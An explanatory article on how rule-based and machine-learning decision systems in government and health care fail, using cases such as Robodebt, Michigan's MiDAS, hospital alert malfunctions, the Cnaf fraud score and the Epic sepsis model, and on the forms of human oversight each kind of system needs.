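# Rule-based and machine-learning systems: how their risks differ and how much human oversight each use needs

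## What separates a rule-based system from one that learns from data?

Organisations use software to make or prepare decisions, such as whether a household gets a benefit, which patient a nurse should call first, or which tray a letter drops into. In a rule-based system, people write the decision rules themselves, as conditions and consequences. In a machine-learning system, or learned system, people gather examples and a training program fits the decision rule to them.

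The distinction affects how much checking a system needs because it changes who could have spotted an error, and when. A lawyer or a tester can read a written rule before the software handles its first case, whereas a fitted rule is a set of numbers that nobody chose one by one. A single organisation may use both kinds. France's family-benefits branch (the Cnaf nationally, the Caf locally) calculates housing benefit with a rule-based program called CRISTAL, which Merigoux (2023) set out to replicate in *Experience report*. The branch also uses a learned score to help choose some households for inspection.

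### Deciding by written rules

A rule-based system takes facts about a case, tests them against conditions, and applies a consequence wherever a condition holds. Programmers can chain the rules, so that the consequence of one becomes a fact for the next. Take an invented housing benefit with three rules:

1. If the household includes a child, the monthly income limit is €1,400; otherwise it is €1,100.
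2. If income is at or below the limit and savings are below €10,000, the household is eligible.
3. If the household is eligible, the benefit is half the rent, up to €300 a month.

An applicant with one child earns €1,250 a month, pays €560 in rent and has €4,000 in savings. Rule 1 sets her income limit at €1,400. She is eligible under rule 2 because her income and savings are within the two ceilings. Rule 3 awards her half her rent, €280. On an income of €1,401 she would get nothing, and a clerk could point to the line responsible. If someone had forgotten to record the child, rule 1 would set the limit at €1,100, she would be ineligible under rule 2, and a clerk could trace the refusal to that one wrong entry.

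The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s worked this way on a larger scale. A knowledge base held the if–then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them to the facts of a case to draw conclusions. Stanford's MYCIN recommended antibiotics for severe infections. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which grew to about 2,500 rules, had processed 80,000 computer orders by 1986.

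Real benefit law has far more than three rules. For French housing benefit, Merigoux (2022) counted six modes of calculation, four different formulas and 80 pages of official calculation material. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for legal texts, covers French family benefits that depend on the number of children. The program for 27 articles of the Social Security Code has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law itself, and contains 83 definitions and rules.

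Whoever turns a statute into code has to settle points that the statute left open. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of French housing benefit, identified three kinds of small choice that developers make without anyone noticing: leaving something imprecise, simplifying, and making part of the law invisible. The researchers had no access to the source code of the Cnaf's CRISTAL software. They simulated it from the letter of the law and interviewed the ministry staff who write that law, so their evidence on what the Cnaf's programmers chose is indirect.

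### Deciding by a fitted score

Suppose instead that the authority has no written rules for this benefit, only 10,000 old claims and the decision an official made on each. It could train a model on them. For each claim, the training program receives a few facts (here income, rent and whether there is a child) and the outcome, granted or refused. A common method is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the claim was granted. The program starts with arbitrary weights, compares its probabilities with the recorded decisions, and adjusts the weights to make those decisions as probable as the formula allows. People then choose the probability above which the software grants a claim.

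Say that training produces these weights, with income and rent in hundreds of euros and "child" equal to 1 or 0:

$z = 2.0 - 0.4 \times \text{income} + 0.5 \times \text{rent} + 1.2 \times \text{child}$

$p = 1 / (1 + e^{-z})$

For the same applicant, income contributes −5.0 to $z$, rent +2.8 and the child +1.2. Adding the constant gives a $z$ of 1.0 and a $p$ of 0.73. If the authority has set the cut-off at 0.70, she gets the benefit.

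Anyone who can read the formula can see how much each fact counts. Raising $e$ to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio, as the French digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net (2026) explains in a court filing about the inspection score. Here the weight for having a child is 1.2, and $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.3, so having a child multiplies the odds of a grant by about 3.3 when everything else stays the same.

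The two systems reach the same decision for this applicant, but small changes to her case make their decisions differ. At an income of €1,300 she still qualifies under the written rules, but her probability in the model falls to 0.69, below the cut-off. With savings of €50,000 she no longer qualifies under the written rules, but her probability is still 0.73 because savings were not among the model's inputs. The model does have an implicit income limit. For a parent paying €560 in rent it is about €1,288, and every further €100 of rent raises it by €125. These figures result from the weights and the cut-off, and nobody chose them directly. The model also doesn't calculate how much to pay, so the authority would still need a written rule for the amount.

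The French inspection score has the same mathematical form. Officials first deployed such a score in 2010, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, and the special investigations that can follow may include unannounced home visits and a search of bank records. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the version in use since January 2026. The Cnaf trained it on 12,000 randomly drawn files that inspectors had checked. The model estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months, which was true of 18% of the files in the sample.

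The score combines two logistic models, one with 17 variables for the months before the branch began to pre-fill income declarations and one with 11 for the months after. In the first model, an average in-work benefit above €250 a month multiplies the odds of such an overpayment by 2.7, compared with a household that receives none. Having a legal guardian run the file multiplies them by 0.3. A household with both features would have about 0.8 times the baseline odds. Once the weights are set, the Cnaf freezes the model for several years, so the system does not keep learning while it is in use.

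People still make many of the decisions in a learned system without deriving them from the data. The Cnaf chose the €600 and the six months. It also chose to look only for overpayments, although underpayments make up a quarter of the money its checks correct. It did so because about 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. The Cnaf also chose to leave out nationality, sex and address.

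In the Brookings Institution's *Why AI is just automation*, Josh Kroll argues that a decision rule discovered by machine learning is still a rule because it maps inputs to outputs, though it may be too complex for a person to have written. He is right, so an observer can't tell much about whether a system was learned from the fact that it produces a score. Stanford's hospital system used a points formula to ration scarce COVID-19 vaccine doses, and only five of its 1,300 resident doctors made the first group, but people can write a formula like that by hand. A system is learned if its weights came from examples, and an observer has to look at its history, not its output, to find that out.

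### Five categories

The two-way split is too coarse for some purposes. A three-weight formula and a chatbot both learn from data, but an official can work through only the formula with a calculator. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) proposes five categories. It separates systems only where the technical difference changes what officials, citizens or auditors can do, so better accuracy alone does not justify a new category.

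| Category | Question that separates it from the one before | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | (starting point: people wrote all the rules) | Benefit eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California |
| Glass-box | Do any of the rules come from data? | The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, a logistic regression that scores families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect |
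| Black-box | Has the learned logic become too complex for experts to inspect? | Amazon's abandoned résumé screener |
| General-purpose | Did the developer train the model for general tasks first, leaving others to adapt it? | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | Does the system act over time, beyond returning an output for each input? | Estonia's Bürokratt, a chatbot under conversion into a system that queries government databases on its own initiative |

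Hand-coded systems are the rule-based systems described above. The invented benefit score and the French inspection score are both glass-box models. The best-known general-purpose systems are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and users direct with written instructions. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions. General-purpose systems are a type of black-box system, and agentic systems are a type of general-purpose system.

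Some of these distinctions are sharper than others. Whether any rule came from data has a yes-or-no answer, but how well an expert can inspect a model is a matter of degree. Rystrøm and colleagues concede that a regression with thousands of variables can easily be more than a person can follow, though they still rate glass-box models as easier to audit than black-box ones. The general-purpose distinction is more about control than readability. An agency that rents a language model usually doesn't hold the training data, as it would if it had trained its own black-box model, and may be tempted to trust the supplier's test results in place of its own. Scholars also dispute whether hand-coded systems count as "AI", and the same question arises in the legal definitions.

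Research on government is often unclear about which of the five types of system it covers. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers published between 2019 and 2025 in public administration and digital government journals, and could not tell with certainty what type of system 50 of them (55%) studied. Among the papers that did make it clear, 19 studied black-box systems, 11 general-purpose systems, four glass-box systems and two hand-coded systems. None studied agents. Of the 91 papers, 31% motivated their work with a different type of system from the one they examined, and 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence allowed.

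The researchers call these rates conservative because a second coder could remove a flag but never add one. However, the coding instructions pushed the 55% upward by telling coders to apply the label "underspecified" aggressively. A paper about a "risk scoring system" that named no technique received the label even when the type of system was easy to guess. The figure therefore measures missing description, which is not quite the same as confusion. It also covers only the most cited work in one field, and does not cover health care or credit. Even so, someone reading a finding about "algorithms in government" has good reason to ask which kind of system it concerns before applying it to another kind.

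### Failure modes, predictability and auditability

A failure mode is a distinct way a system goes wrong, with its own cause and pattern of victims. If a programmer typed €1,040 for €1,400 in rule 1 of the invented benefit, the software would wrongly refuse parents with incomes between those two sums and treat everyone else correctly. If the 10,000 old claims dated from years when rents were much lower, the fitted weight on rent might be slightly wrong for every applicant, but only those near the cut-off would get a different answer.

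Predictability is how well people can say before use which cases a system will get wrong, and how often. People can sometimes predict one without the other. A tester who notices the mistyped limit can identify exactly which households it affects. Testing the fitted score on a thousand old claims kept out of training reveals its error rate, but less about which future claims it will get wrong.

Auditability is how well an outsider can establish afterwards why a system gave an output and whether that output was correct. The French score does well on the first part, but the second is disputed. The Cnaf put the code online on 15 January 2026, so an outsider with a household's data can recalculate its score. The Cnaf has not released the training data, however. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports La Quadrature du Net's objection that, without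 those data, nobody outside can check whether the weights reproduce a social bias. The association and some fifteen others had already gone to France's highest administrative court in October 2024 to have the score abandoned.

### Five forms of human oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people check, correct or stop a system. These arrangements differ mainly in what people check and when.

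When a person must approve each case, no output takes effect until they have agreed to it. A pharmacist does this by reading every computer-printed label before handing over the medicine. Caf inspectors do something close to it when they receive a list of households, ranked from highest to lowest risk score, and decide whom to check. They may depart from the list, for instance to plan a sensible route for home visits. Caf intends to track how many files at each risk level remain unchecked after several months, which should give some idea of whether inspectors use their own judgment or just follow the list.

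Under sampled review, people check a selection of cases and let the rest through. Each year Caf inspectors check 6,000 files drawn at random. Random checks can find mistakes in households that no score would have flagged, and two years of them supplied the training data for the 2026 model.

Monitoring totals can reveal a problem without examining individual cases, though it may not immediately show the cause. For the inspection score, the Cnaf plans to measure whether groups defined by sex, nationality, disability, student status and other characteristics appear among inspected households more or less often than expected. It will also compare the score's results with those of a random draw and of a simple rule that picks the households receiving the most money.

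People review changes to a system before the new version goes live. For example, Caf's ethics committee reviewed a new model's data, method and variables in June 2025, about seven months before inspectors began to use it, according to the committee's minutes (Caf, 2025).

The person affected by a decision starts the appeal, as when a driver contests a parking fine. Kroll argues that automated decisions need appeals as much as bureaucratic ones do, along with officials who can make exceptions and records of how the system operated. An appeal can correct only errors that someone notices and has time to contest, so a household that does not know it is receiving too little will not file one.

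## How do rule-based systems fail?

Most errors in written rules resemble the mistyped income limit in the hypothetical housing benefit. The software tests the same condition in every case, so a mistake in the condition affects everyone who meets it for as long as the rule is in use.

A clerk who misreads the law repeats the mistake only in her own cases. Another clerk may decide a similar case correctly, and an applicant or a supervisor may notice the difference. When a single program decides every case, applicants in the same position all get the same wrong answer, so those who compare their letters see no difference and conclude that the answer must be the law. But once someone finds the faulty line of code, a programmer can correct it for everyone and search the records for the people it affected.

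### Seven ways a rule can go wrong

Some of the best-documented failures come from hospitals, where record systems use written rules to show doctors alerts, such as a reminder to order a test. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) reports 68 faulty alerts from 14 clinical sites in the United States.

The simplest fault is code that does not match the law or policy behind it. If a statute sets a limit on income after tax but the programmer applies it to income before tax, the software wrongly refuses everyone whose income is above the limit before tax but below it after tax. In one of the hospital cases, an expert correctly specified an alert about chlamydia screening for young women, but an analyst typed the wrong minimum age (for example, 10 instead of 16), so the alert appeared for girls too young for the screening.

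Code that matches its specification can also fail when it meets a kind of case nobody foresaw. Rule 1 of the invented benefit depends on whether the household includes a child, which has no good answer when a child spends alternate weeks with each parent. One hospital wanted an alert for all patients on heparins, a family of blood thinners, but an expert listed the codes for only one type, so the alert never appeared for patients on the other. Other alerts required a numeric potassium result and malfunctioned when the laboratory returned the words "specimen hemolyzed".

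Two rules can each be correct but produce a bad result together. Suppose a second program pays parents a €50 child supplement and the housing program counts it as income. A parent who earns €1,380 a month and pays €560 in rent gains the €50, goes over the €1,400 limit and loses €280 in housing benefit. In a real hospital case, several alerts shared one definition of coronary artery disease. A specialist changed the definition to fix one alert and broke another, not knowing that both used it. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to keep in mind, even though people wrote them all.

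Rules also go out of date. If parliament raises the income limit to €1,500 and nobody edits rule 1, the software keeps refusing parents who now qualify. This can also happen without a change in the law. At one medical center, an alert reminded doctors to check blood levels of the drug carbamazepine, and the rule identified patients by a list of product codes. When a new brand came onto the market, staff added it to the hospital's drug dictionary but not to the rule, so doctors whose patients took the new brand got no reminders. Elsewhere, someone had to switch on a flu-vaccination alert each season, and in two separate years it stayed off because that person was on leave.

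A sharp cut-off can do harm even when the code applies the rule correctly, as when a parent loses the whole housing benefit over one extra euro of income. Lawmakers can soften this with a taper, which withdraws a benefit gradually as income rises, but some conditions are yes-or-no by nature. A chapter in Part II of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Money, Power, and AI* (2023) describes an app that Arkansas adopted to verify the work of carers for disabled people. Carers triggered a breach if they left the property to run an errand or go out with the client.

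A rule may disadvantage a group without mentioning it. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six consecutive months, which could exclude women on maternity leave. The rule doesn't mention sex, so someone reading the code could miss this effect. Someone has to compare the results for men and women to find it.

Finally, a correct rule gives a wrong answer when the facts it receives are wrong, as when a clerk forgets to record a child. The false facts may come from another computer. Ng (2025) describes in *Robogovt* how bugs in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, made it report shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office treated the figures as evidence and, between 2000 and 2014, wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches.

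### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

How long such faults last depends a good deal on whether they make the software do too much or too little. The best evidence comes from an earlier investigation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced four faults through alert logs, source code and interviews with developers. They estimated the damage by fitting a trend, adjusted for weekends, to the days when each alert had worked, then comparing the number of alerts the trend predicted with the number doctors saw.

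| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade had a side effect | A weekend and the following Monday | 859,182 extra alerts |
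| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | An outside service reported that no drug belonged to that class | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The number of patients affected is smaller than the number of alerts, because the same alert can appear several times for one person.

Users complained about both floods of extra alerts almost at once. On the weekend of the upgrade, for example, the software recommended a mammogram and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy. The two silent faults lasted for years. The amiodarone alerts declined so slowly that even their daily totals looked normal at first. Patients who already took the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. The rule applied only after a year of treatment, so new patients did not affect the totals for the first twelve months. A researcher discovered the fault by chance when he tried to demonstrate the alert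 during a comparison of vendors' systems and it did not appear. The hospital fixed the fault the next day.

The lead alert was harder to explain. Its rule had stray conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status. Nobody had specified which values should count, so the software treated both conditions as false for every child, and the alert stopped working. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing, and the matching alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working. Hospital staff were supposed to log each rule change by hand, but they had no entry for this one. There was also an automatic log, but a bug had made it unusable for reconstructing the sequence of changes. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had said. Because rules can change, reading the current version is not enough to explain a decision made years ago.

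In the larger collection of 68 faults, the most common causes were mistakes in building a rule (14 cases), mistakes in designing it (11), new codes or terms that nobody had added to the rule (10) and defects in the record software itself (10). Another seven arose when staff moved rules from a test system to the live one. Just over half of the alerts, 37, had been faulty since their first day in use. Users reported 37 of the 68 faults, while testing found only five.

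The collection contains 33 alerts that appeared when they shouldn't have and 18 that failed to appear. Missing alerts are probably more common than those counts suggest, since users seldom report an alert they never saw. When one hospital lost its connection to an outside service that checked orders for scans, no alerts appeared for four days and nobody complained. Staff found out only because an automatic monitor detected that a rule that normally fired over 1,000 times a day had stopped firing.

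Neither study shows how often rules fail in hospitals generally. People noticed and chose to report some of the 68 cases, and the researchers found the others in logs. In the Boston team's survey, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers had experienced at least one malfunction, but they were volunteers from a mailing list, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to answer. But the same kinds of fault recur. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine more malfunctions, often in rules that failed to distinguish drugs that act on the whole body from drugs that act locally. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) still lists inadequate logic, incorrect content and alerts with the same trigger conditions among the causes.

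### Robodebt

A doctor can still order a test when an alert is faulty, but the output of Australia's Robodebt scheme was a debt. According to Services Australia, which now administers the country's benefits, the scheme ran under several official names from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

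Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services already compared the incomes people declared with the annual totals employers sent to the tax office, and treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. They contacted each person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records before raising any debt.

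The new scheme replaced most of that work with an automatic procedure:

1. Software compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared and flagged any discrepancy.
2. A letter told the person to go online and explain the discrepancy.
3. If the person did not reply, gave no sufficient explanation or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period that the employer had stated, often the whole financial year.
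4. Wherever this average exceeded the amount a person could earn without losing benefit, the software treated the excess benefit as an overpayment and raised a debt. The department also added a penalty of 10% to debts.

A hypothetical case shows how step 3 creates a false debt. A woman earns 26,000 dollars in 13 fortnights of work, or 2,000 dollars a fortnight. She is out of work for the other 13 fortnights of the year and draws benefit only then. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing.

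The software divides her 26,000 dollars by 26 and gets 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Suppose the first 300 dollars of fortnightly income don't reduce the benefit and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The software then calculates an overpayment of (1,000 − 300) × 0.5 = 350 dollars for each fortnight she was on benefit. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a false debt of 4,550 dollars, which a 10% penalty raises to 5,005.

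If she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, the average would have been right. The rule therefore went wrong mainly for people with uneven earnings, although its terms did not refer to them. The Conversation reports that 75% of the people affected received Newstart, the unemployment benefit, or Youth Allowance. These recipients are likely to move in and out of short jobs.

Step 3 was the main route in practice, although it looks like a fallback for the few who failed to answer. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, partly because the department wrote to old addresses about debts from years before. Its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some who did log on confirmed the employer's total because it was correct for the year,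 and nobody had warned them that the software would then average it. The system also sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and when it failed to match an employer's name it could count the same earnings twice.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers used to review that many files in a year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone who had been through the online system. Newspapers were already reporting many demonstrably wrong debts by then.

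The Commission's most damaging findings concern what officials knew. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. A memorandum to ministers in February 2015 included the department's advice that the plan would need new legislation and possibly a change of policy. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

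Outside checks did little to stop Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme's business rules in 2017 and concluded that they accurately reflected law and policy, and ministers then quoted his report against critics. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned, but the department corrected only those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Appeals that leave the rule in place are a weak remedy for an error that the rule repeats. According to the chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute, tribunals corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt's errors.

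Two court cases ended the practice. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady fortnightly income. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on averages alone, and the Federal Court soon declared that such averages could not establish a debt. In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The Commission later called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

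Counts of the people affected vary because they measure different things. The plan started from 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years, which were mismatches between records, not people with debts. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the government raised 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million. The Commission also reports that about 381,000 people received refunds, worth 746 million dollars, and that debts of 1.751 billion were written off. Ng speaks of more than 600,000 people with inflated debts, roughly the number whom the class action represented. The most direct estimate of the number of people with unlawful debts is 433,000.

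The government settled that class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Ng reports a settlement of 112 million dollars with no admission of liability, whereas The New Daily (2023) puts it at 1.2 billion. The larger sum probably includes refunds and cancelled debts as well as the new compensation.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency built a similar shortcut into its fraud detection system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system cost $46 million, and the state laid off agency staff to save money. Ng calls MiDAS an AI system, but the fault she describes was in a written rule. Programmers had set the software to treat any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and to issue a finding against the claimant by default. The rule therefore treated an employer's typing error or an honest mistake about dates as fraud.

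According to Ng, the system wrongly flagged more than 40,000 residents for suspected fraud from 2013 to 2015. The state charged them penalties of four times the amount it said they owed, plus interest, and took the money from their wages and tax refunds. About 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy.

The share of wrong findings is less certain than the often-repeated figure of 93% suggests. That figure comes from a state review reported by Michigan Public (2016). Sander Levin, a member of Congress, responded by asking the state to review "the other cases" too, so the review had evidently covered only some of them. In May 2017 the agency was partway through reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from the same period. Of those it had reviewed that year, it had reversed 47.5% and confirmed the rest, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress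 in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Neither percentage can be reliably applied to all the findings. Even the lower one means that almost half of the fraud accusations in that batch were wrong, and the agency was reviewing its own decisions.

In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review and to reverse and refund certain findings. The state spent another 20 million dollars to settle a class action in 2022, Bridge Michigan reports. A state audit later found that the agency had programmed MiDAS incorrectly and had often set penalties too low, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The auditors thought it might have missed 840 million dollars in penalties. Claimants had good reason to fight false accusations but were unlikely to complain about penalties that were too small.

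### Who makes policy when rules become code?

Danielle Citron, an American law scholar, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers make policy when they turn it into code. A statute can leave a word such as "income" partly undefined, but a program needs an exact condition, so someone has to choose one. That choice then governs every case the software handles, much as a regulation would. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before adopting it. Nobody does this for code, so a programmer can change the law in practice without the public, or even the agency's leaders, knowing.

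Citron's argument is also about the officials who deal with the public. Rystrøm and colleagues, who cite her on how rule-based systems diffuse accountability, describe discretion moving from individual officials to the software. A caseworker who thinks a result is absurd may no longer be able to change it, and the person who wrote the rule never meets the applicant.

Caseworkers have always made policy too, and their decisions seem harder to inspect than a program's. A hundred officers may interpret "income" in a hundred ways without writing any of them down, while a program contains one interpretation that an outsider could in principle inspect. But that depends on someone publishing the code, and a bad interpretation still affects people until somebody finds it.

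Robodebt supports Citron's worry about hidden policy, though her emphasis on programmers fits the case less well. Officials devised the averaging, a minister approved the plan, and lawyers had spotted the problem before there was any software. The programmers may have carried out their instructions correctly. Comparing code with its specification can catch a mistyped age limit, but not an unlawful specification. The Ombudsman's review shows how easily an unlawful specification can pass such a test.

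The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address something closer to this wider version of the problem. The Commission asked for a clear route to review of automated decisions, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and usability as well as technical soundness. The government accepted these proposals, at least in principle, in November 2023. Publication could well have exposed Robodebt early, since a benefits lawyer who compared the averaging rule with the Social Security Act would have seen the conflict. It would have done little to prevent the failure of the amiodarone alert, because that rule was correct when written and a change in another part of the system later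 broke it.

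## How do machine-learning systems fail?

A learned system can give wrong answers even when its code contains no mistakes and everyone involved has read the law correctly. Training finds weights that fit the examples as a whole, which leaves some individual cases on the wrong side of the cut-off. The examples may also record the wrong thing, or come from a place or period unlike the one in which people use the model. An investigator who reads only the code will miss most of these faults.

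### False alarms from a model that works as designed

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) are improper. Its model flags 80% of the improper claims and 10% of the proper ones. It therefore catches 160 improper claims, misses 40, and wrongly flags 980 proper ones. Only 14% of the 1,140 flagged claims are improper.

The cause is the low base rate, the share of all claims that are improper. Proper claims outnumber improper ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among proper claims produces most of the flags. If 20% of claims were improper, the same model would flag 1,600 improper claims and 800 proper ones, and two-thirds of its flags would be correct. At 2%, the office would have to cut the share of proper claims wrongly flagged from 10% to about 1.6% for half of all flags to be correct.

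Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, because software that never flagged anything would classify 98% of claims correctly, compared with 89.8% for this model. The office could raise the cut-off to reduce the wrong flags, but more improper claims would then go through. Collecting more facts about each claim may help, but only up to a point, because two claimants who match on every fact the model uses get the same score, even if one is honest and the other is not.

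In Robodebt, a lawyer could point to the averaging step and explain why it was wrong. The machine-learning system has no such step, so the office can't get rid of the 980 wrong flags by correcting the code. The office can still decide what happens after a flag. If a clerk rereads the form, wrong flags take up staff time, but if the software suspends payments, 980 households lose money they are entitled to.

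### A proxy in place of the goal

A model learns to predict the outcome recorded in its training data. That outcome is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. For example, hospitals want to know which patients need the most care. Need is hard to measure, but insurers already have exact records of what each patient cost.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It predicted costs from one year's insurance claims. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile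 for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but equal costs did not mean equal illness. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Spending therefore partly measured how easily people could get care.

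Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to NIHCM, an American health-care research foundation, their simulation replaced patients above the selection threshold with less healthy Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

The researchers then offered developers free help to remove such bias. Others have since looked for ways to detect a bad proxy early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that compares outcomes a model could be trained to predict, in this case total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The paper reports that records of only 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased outcome.

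*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that ordinary testing would probably have passed the original algorithm, because cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity. Someone has to ask separately whether cost is an acceptable substitute for need. A written rule could contain the same mistake, for example by enrolling everyone whose care cost more than a certain sum last year. But a doctor who read that rule would see that it used cost, while one who receives a "risk score" may never learn what risk it measures.

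### Records that are wrong or missing

A model can also fail when the outcome is well chosen but the records of it are wrong. Suppose the officials who decided the 10,000 old housing claims often refused people without a formal lease, although the law let them claim. The archive records these refusals as if they were correct, so the training program adjusts the model's weights to reproduce them. In a test on other claims from the same archive, each wrong refusal the model reproduces counts as a success, and the model could score very well while repeating the officials' mistake.

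Medical records have similar faults. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin. Their accuracy differs between racial groups, so a model trained on the readings reproduces the error. Diagnoses can also reflect a doctor's judgment or a clinic's resources as much as the patient's condition.

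Missing records are harder to notice. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap* (2024), discuss an employment office that wants to predict which job seekers would benefit from a training programme. If the office has only ever offered the programme to certain people, its data can't show how others would have done. Groups that are expensive to reach are also likely to be under-represented, and the model will then fit everyone else better.

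A model's predictions can also distort the data later used to retrain it. Police who send more patrols to neighbourhoods with high predicted crime will probably make more arrests there, whatever the true crime rate. If someone retrains the model on those arrests, the new data will seem to confirm the original prediction. France's Cnaf avoided part of this problem by training its 2026 inspection score on randomly selected files.

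### Models in new places and at new times

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues distinguish a change in the people from a change in how their characteristics relate to outcomes. If an employment office trains a model in a city and uses it in a rural district, the ages and qualifications of job seekers may differ. If the local factory then closes, a qualification that used to lead to a job may no longer do so. This second kind of shift is harder to correct. Shifts can also be sudden, as when COVID-19 made older data unreliable for prediction. In all these cases, a test on old data overestimates how well the model will work.

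The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much a developer's results can differ from outside results. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells record software to hospitals, built the model to alert staff to patients at risk. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the original version was a penalised logistic regression, the same type of formula as the invented housing score but with a penalty for large weights.

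Hundreds of American hospitals were using the sepsis model before anyone had independently evaluated it. Wong and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. These rates imply roughly 180 alerts for every 1,000 stays, about 22 of them correct, and about 44 patients with sepsis who got no alert.

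Wong and colleagues also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

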